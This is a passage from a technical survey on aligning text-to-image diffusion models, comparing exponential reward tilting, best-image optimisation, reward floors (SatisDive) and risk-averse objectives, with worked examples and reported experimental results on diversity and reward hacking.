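The text-to-image experiments described earlier report the best image of each run or the average reward, sometimes with a measure of diversity or coverage. An exact sampler need not produce the highest-scoring image, and none of these metrics uses reference samples from the tilt.

Karczewski and colleagues came closer on ImageNet, where they checked tilted images against reweighted samples from the untilted model.

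The same kind of test is practical for text-to-image models at mild settings. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, ImageReward scores vary by about half a point per prompt, so λ = 4 puts λs near 2, and 5,500 base images give a reference set with an effective size of 100. Kim, Kim and colleagues generated four images in 7.1 seconds with this model, so the set would take under three hours per prompt. At λ = 20, the setting in the trust-region experiments, the tilt is too far from the base for this method, and the only option left is a chain of intermediate tilts.

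## Should a text-to-image model aim for the tilt or for the single best image?

The tests in the previous section measure how far a sampler is from the tilt, on the assumption that the tilt is the right target. A user cares about whether the pictures on the screen include a good one, not about that distance.

### One picture or several

The argument for the single best image is that someone who types a prompt usually wants one picture, so any image with less than the highest reward seems wasted. In the running example, the tilt at λ = 1 still draws more than a quarter of its images from A, the kind with the lowest reward. It does so because the KL penalty keeps it close to the pretrained model, but users didn't ask for that closeness.

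The case for the tilt is that the developer doesn't know exactly which image a user wants, and many tools show several at once. A prompt leaves most of the picture open, people who type the same prompt want different things, and the reward only roughly predicts what they like.

Suppose two thirds of users want C and the other third want B. Each user gives the kind of image they want a reward of 3 and everything else 0. The average rewards for A, B and C are then 0, 1 and 2, as before. The table shows the share of users who see at least one image of the kind they want.

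| Target | One image shown | Four images shown |
|---|---|---|
| Base distribution | 17% | 48% |
| Tilt at λ = 1 | 35% | 83% |
| Tilt at λ = 2 | 53% | 90% |
| Tilt at λ = 3 | 62% | 81% |
| Only C | 67% | 67% |

If the tool shows one image, aiming for the single best image works better than any finite tilt. With four images, a moderate tilt serves far more people than a generator that makes only C, which leaves out a third of them at any batch size. But no tilt in the table does as well as a batch of two images, one B and one C, which serves everyone. Independent draws can produce the same image more than once, and the tilt doesn't control how the images in a batch differ.

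### Disagreement that the average hides

The good share that the tilt gives B in this example doesn't depend on a third of users wanting it, because the rewards 0, 1 and 2 would be the same if everybody liked B moderately. Suppose instead that half the users give A, B and C rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and the other half give 0, 1 and 2. Every kind then has an average reward of 1, so the tilt equals the base distribution at every λ. Half the users want C, but they see it 10 per cent of the time.

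Tilting separately for each group at λ = 1 and mixing the results equally would raise C's share to 18 per cent, but this requires knowing the groups. Anonymous choices don't determine even the average reward, as the section on DPO explained. A tilt by a pooled reward keeps some variety, but the proportions come from the base model and are a poor guide to how tastes divide.

The argument from underspecified prompts has the same problem. In *POET*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for features that a generator adds without being asked. They produced ten images with FLUX.1-dev and optimised a string of words until it matched all of them in CLIP's feature space. For "An ancient artist is composing a piece of work", the result included the words "experienced", "beard", "apostle" and "writing". If the reward does not depend on the artist's age and sex, the exact tilt reproduces this default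 in the base model's proportions. A tilt preserves the base model's range, which may be much narrower than the range of things users could mean.

### What people do with several images

POET uses the discovered features to make the images more varied. A language model rewrites the prompt to vary these features, and a filter drops rewrites that differ too much from the original. On 1,000 captions, the average distance between images for one prompt rose from 0.24 to 0.48. Rewriting prompts without first finding the shared features gave a distance of 0.41.

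Han and colleagues then studied 28 people working on advertisements, travel posters, game characters and interiors. Participants saw four images per prompt, could revise the prompt up to five times, and then chose a favourite from everything they had generated. Compared with plain FLUX, they judged POET's images more diverse and were satisfied after fewer prompts. This is direct evidence that variety helps people who end up with one picture. The study doesn't test the tilt, though, because the variety came from new prompts. The participants also came from American college campuses, and the recruiters favoured people who knew AI tools or studied creative subjects.

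In *Expandora* (2025), graphic designers report that text-to-image models give them a predictable range of pictures or lead them to fixate on the first ones. A tool that proposed varied prompts led participants to try more semantically diverse ones. The same participants also asked for help refining an idea once they had found it, so one person may want a wide spread of images early on and a narrow one later.

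Alternatives can be useful even when there is a clear overall favourite. In *Text-to-Image Generation for Vocabulary Learning Using the Keyword Method* (2025), participants picked the best image in four rounds and then the best of all. DALL-E 2 won about 60 per cent of the final choices, and the rest went to less popular generators. Two thirds of the final sets contained images from two or more generators. The study compared generators, not sampling distributions, but showing only the average favourite would have removed the choices that went to the others.

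Variety also matters beyond the individual user. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* cites Doshi and Hauser's finding that AI help can raise the ratings of individual stories while making the stories more alike. Each writer benefits, but readers get less variety across stories, which ratings of individual stories don't measure.

### Does the tilt protect against a flawed reward?

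*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that each image reward captures only one aspect of quality, such as visual appeal or fidelity to the prompt, so a model can score well and still produce poor images. Suppose the reward is r = v + e, where v is the image's true quality and e is the reward model's error. The tilt then weights each image by exp(λv) exp(λe). If v and e are independent under the base distribution, the tilt reweights each separately, and true quality has exactly the distribution it would have under a perfect reward. The error increases the KL divergence from the base distribution and reduces variety, but does no other harm.

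That reassuring result depends on the error having thin tails. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves that a KL penalty fails when the error is heavy-tailed, meaning extreme errors are much more common than exponential decay would allow. A model can then raise its average reward without limit by moving a tiny amount of probability to images with enormous errors, while the KL penalty stays small and average true quality barely changes.

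Many image rewards are bounded, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to them, but a finite version of the problem remains. Suppose that D, the one-in-a-million kind of image with reward 6 from the previous section, is a glitch that the reward model overrates. The tilt gives it 0.02 per cent of the output at λ = 1, 1.9 per cent at λ = 2, 58 per cent at λ = 3 and 99 per cent at λ = 4, whereas a model trained for the single best image would make only D if it found it. D overtakes C when λ times the gap in reward between them exceeds the log of the base model's odds of making C rather than D, which happens here at λ ≈ 2.9. A mild tilt therefore keeps the glitch rare, but a strong one lets it dominate the output, and the developer can't tell which side of the threshold a given λ is on without knowing how rare and how overrated the worst glitches are.

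### Sameness in preference-tuned models

Flaws in real rewards give a tuned model's images a recognisable look. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, used DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO to tune FLUX.1-dev on the reward model HPSv2.1. They tested the models on 3,200 prompts that specify faces, art styles, layouts and lighting. The tuned models drew nearly identical faces for prompts that described different people, and did not follow requests for black-and-white or dark images. In the table, a lower face score means more varied faces, and style coverage measures the range of art styles.

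| Model | HPSv2.1 | GenEval | Face score | Style coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.310 | 0.663 | 0.280 | 0.179 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.361 | 0.522 | 0.348 | 0.130 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.367 | 0.517 | 0.391 | 0.044 |
| Corrected reward | 0.343 | 0.636 | 0.251 | 0.253 |

The prompts spell out what should vary, so this loss hurts even a user who wants one picture. The drop in GenEval score also suggests this.

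Chen and colleagues blame the reward model. HPSv2.1 gives higher scores to smooth, glossy pictures, and it scored an oily, over-rendered image highly for a prompt that specified minimalism. Adding the word "realistic" to the prompt lowered the score of a glossy image. Their remedy, the last row of the table, learns a direction in the reward model's text features and scores images against the prompt shifted along that direction. Stage one fits the direction so that images from the untuned generator score highly. This may explain part of the remedy's effect, because it moves the reward towards what the base model already makes, somewhat as a KL penalty would.

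These results are clearer evidence against the reward than against the tilt. Flow-GRPO has a KL penalty, but Chen and colleagues complain that its coefficient needs extensive manual tuning, and the section on fine-tuning showed that Flow-GRPO's reward normalisation can leave it without a finite tilt to converge to. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) observes that early stopping halts training before the collapse but doesn't remove the cause.

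### A floor under every image

A third position rejects both targets. Zhai, Kasa and colleagues (2026), in *Traversing the Satisfaction-Diversity Frontier in Text-to-Image Diffusion*, argue that a user who compares several images needs each of them to be good enough and all of them to differ. They borrow Herbert Simon's term satisficing, which means looking for an acceptable option instead of the best one. For a batch of K images, their target is

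π(x_0^1, …, x_0^K) ∝ Π_k p(x_0^k) 1[r(x_0^k) ≥ ρ] × 1[D(x_0^1, …, x_0^K) ≥ δ],

where each 1[·] is one if its condition holds and zero otherwise, ρ is the reward floor, D is the diversity of the batch and δ is the minimum diversity.

Their objection to the tilt is that exp(λr) is positive for every image, so if the base model gives any probability to images below the floor, the tilt does too at every finite λ. In the running example with the floor at 1, four draws from the tilt at λ = 1 are all above the floor only 27 per cent of the time. The objection weakens as λ grows, and at λ = 3 the figure is 95 per cent, but by then most of the images are C.

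Adding a diversity bonus to the tilt's exponent doesn't guarantee a minimum reward for each image either. If the exponent is λ times the total reward plus μ times the diversity, one unit of diversity makes up for a loss of μ/λ in reward, so the diversity a bad picture adds to a batch can make up for its low reward.

Without the diversity condition, the floor's target is the base distribution restricted to acceptable images, which is the infinite-λ tilt for a reward of 1 above the floor and 0 below it. In the running example, it gives 75 per cent B and 25 per cent C, with a mean reward of 1.25 and a KL divergence of 0.92 nats. The ordinary tilt reaches the same mean at 0.51 nats but produces A 19 per cent of the time. Images above the floor keep their base proportions, so the glitch D gets only about 2.5 in a million, but if the floor rises above 2, D is the only image left. *Catastrophic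 Goodhart* proves more generally that conditioning on a high reward fails under heavy-tailed error, just as the KL penalty does.

Zhai and colleagues prove that varying the floor gives the best possible trade-offs between guaranteed reward and diversity. The proof assumes that diversity depends only on which images a distribution can produce, not on how often it produces them. Under that assumption, the base and the tilt at λ = 3 are equally diverse, although the chance that two images are of the same kind is 0.46 for the base and 0.75 for the tilt. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the diversity measure used in their experiments, which is the average distance between images.

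### SatisDive in practice

Rejection sampling from the batch target would discard nearly every batch, so SatisDive approximates the target. It denoises K images together and predicts the clean version of each at a few steps. The cutoff is the best predicted reward in the batch minus a tolerance Δ. Gradient updates raise the rewards of images below the cutoff and push apart those above it. Late in the run, SatisDive overwrites any image that is still below the cutoff and not improving fast enough with a copy of a better one. Fresh noise and the diversity updates then separate the two. Because the cutoff is relative to the best image in the batch, a batch of uniformly poor images passes, so the sampler doesn't enforce the floor in the formula.

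The main experiments produced four images for each of 499 prompts from Pick-a-Pic. The reward was HPSv3 for FLUX.1-dev and ImageReward for SANA-1.6B, a smaller open model. The scoring floor was the unsteered model's median reward over all prompts. The DreamSim column gives the average distance between images in a batch.

| Generator | Method | Worst of four | DreamSim | Images above floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
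| FLUX | Unsteered | 8.60 | 0.663 | 50% |
| FLUX | FK steering | 9.54 | 0.306 | 57% |
| FLUX | DAS | 10.06 | 0.059 | 61% |
| FLUX | SatisDive | 9.39 | 0.555 | 55% |
| SANA | Unsteered | 0.41 | 0.706 | 50% |
| SANA | FK steering | 1.06 | 0.254 | 63% |
| SANA | DAS | 1.10 | 0.016 | 60% |
| SANA | SatisDive, Δ = 0.3 | 1.29 | 0.591 | 74% |

Zhai and colleagues also varied λ for FK steering and Δ for SatisDive and compared the two methods at equal DreamSim. SatisDive's worst image scored up to 0.43 higher on FLUX and 0.70 higher on SANA. For scale, the worst of four unsteered images falls about 1.05 below the average on FLUX and 0.50 below on SANA.

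The comparison is fair to FK steering as people use it but gives little evidence about the tilt, because all four FK images come from one run and can share an ancestor, whereas four independent draws from the tilt would not. An experiment by Zhai and colleagues supports this reading. They capped the reward in DAS at the floor, so that images above it no longer competed on reward, and DreamSim on SANA rose only from 0.016 to 0.066. If competition for ever higher rewards had made the images so similar, the cap should have reduced the similarity much more.

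The ablations on FLUX are less favorable to SatisDive. Without the late copying, the worst image scored 8.58 and DreamSim was 0.68, practically the same as for unsteered FLUX. Removing the diversity penalty instead lowered DreamSim only from 0.56 to 0.54. So nearly all of the gain on FLUX came from replacing a poor image with a variation on a better one, which happened on 314 of the 499 prompts. These replacements also reduced variety, since the copy and its original were 0.195 apart on average, much closer than two ordinary images for the same prompt.

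SatisDive barely changed the rewards it didn't optimise. On FLUX, ImageReward went from 1.02 to 1.04 and PickScore from 22.28 to 22.32. Clearing a reward floor is also weak evidence of image quality when the reward can be exploited. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, DAS put 84 per cent of its images above the ImageReward floor, the highest share of any method, but its average HPSv3 fell to −4.01, compared with 5.77 for the unsteered model.

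### Counting the worst images more heavily

Risk-averse objectives are a compromise between the tilt and the floor. Liang and Yu (2026), in *Risk-Averse Inference-Time Diffusion Model Alignment with Finite-Sample Guarantees*, add the conditional value-at-risk, a measure from finance, which here is the average reward C_s(q) of the worst share s of a model's images. In the notation used here, they maximise

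(1 − w) E_q[r(x_0)] + w C_s(q) − (1/λ) KL(q ‖ p),

where w, between 0 and 1, sets the weight on the worst images. They prove that the optimum is again a tilt of the base distribution, with the reward

r̃(x_0) = (1 − w) r(x_0) − (w/s) max(0, h − r(x_0)).

A one-dimensional search finds the threshold h. With w = 1 and s = 0.2, reward above h is ignored and each point below h counts five times. In the running example at λ = 1, the best h is 1, and the output is 1 per cent A, 74 per cent B and 25 per cent C, almost the same as under the hard floor. When rewards vary continuously, exactly a share s of the output falls below the best h, so poor images become rarer and less bad but don't disappear.

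Since the target is a tilt, existing samplers can target it by using the adjusted reward in place of the ordinary one. Liang and Yu tested this on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with the prompt "cat", using SVDD, the sampler that picks among candidates at each step. For compressibility, the adjusted reward improved the average reward of the worst images from −89.7 to −78.4 and the mean from −73.0 to −67.1. For the aesthetic score, the worst images improved only from 5.52 to 5.53 and the mean from 5.92 to 5.93.

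An exact tilt has the highest mean reward of any distribution with the same KL divergence from the base. An improvement in both figures therefore suggests that the adjusted sampler moved further from the base, as expected when the reward is steeper below h. A comparison at equal KL would show how much of the gain comes from the change of target.

### Who chooses the strength?

Every target here has a parameter (λ, ρ or w) that the mathematics does not determine. In practice, its value often depends on the scale of the reward. For that reason, Zhai and colleagues ran FK steering at λ = 1.5 with HPSv3 and λ = 10 with ImageReward.

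The same λ also affects some prompts much more than others. By the previous section's formula for normally distributed rewards, the tilt at λ = 10 lies 2 nats from the base for a prompt whose rewards have a standard deviation s of 0.2, and 12.5 nats for one with s = 0.5. Dividing λ by s, as GRPO's normalisation does, gives every prompt the same divergence, but it also turns trivial differences into strong preferences when all the images are about equally good. A fixed λ suits prompts whose rewards vary because some images are broken, but works badly when they vary because the reward model prefers one of several readings of the prompt. A global floor has the same weakness, since some prompts score low whatever the sampler does. This is probably one reason only 55 per cent of SatisDive's FLUX images clear the floor.

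A developer could instead build a system that asks users what they want. *Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) tested one with 128 people, who chose a design idea, had up to 15 minutes to work on it and could stop early once a picture satisfied them. Methods that act during sampling can also let users raise λ once their idea is clear, whereas fine-tuning fixes λ for everyone.

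For a model that has to serve all these users, a mild tilt is the safer default, because users can correct too weak a tilt more easily than too strong a one. In the running example, eight draws from the tilt at λ = 1 include at least one C 97 per cent of the time, so a user who wants the top-scoring picture can usually get it with eight times the compute. A user who wants a B can't get one from a generator that makes only C, however many images they draw.
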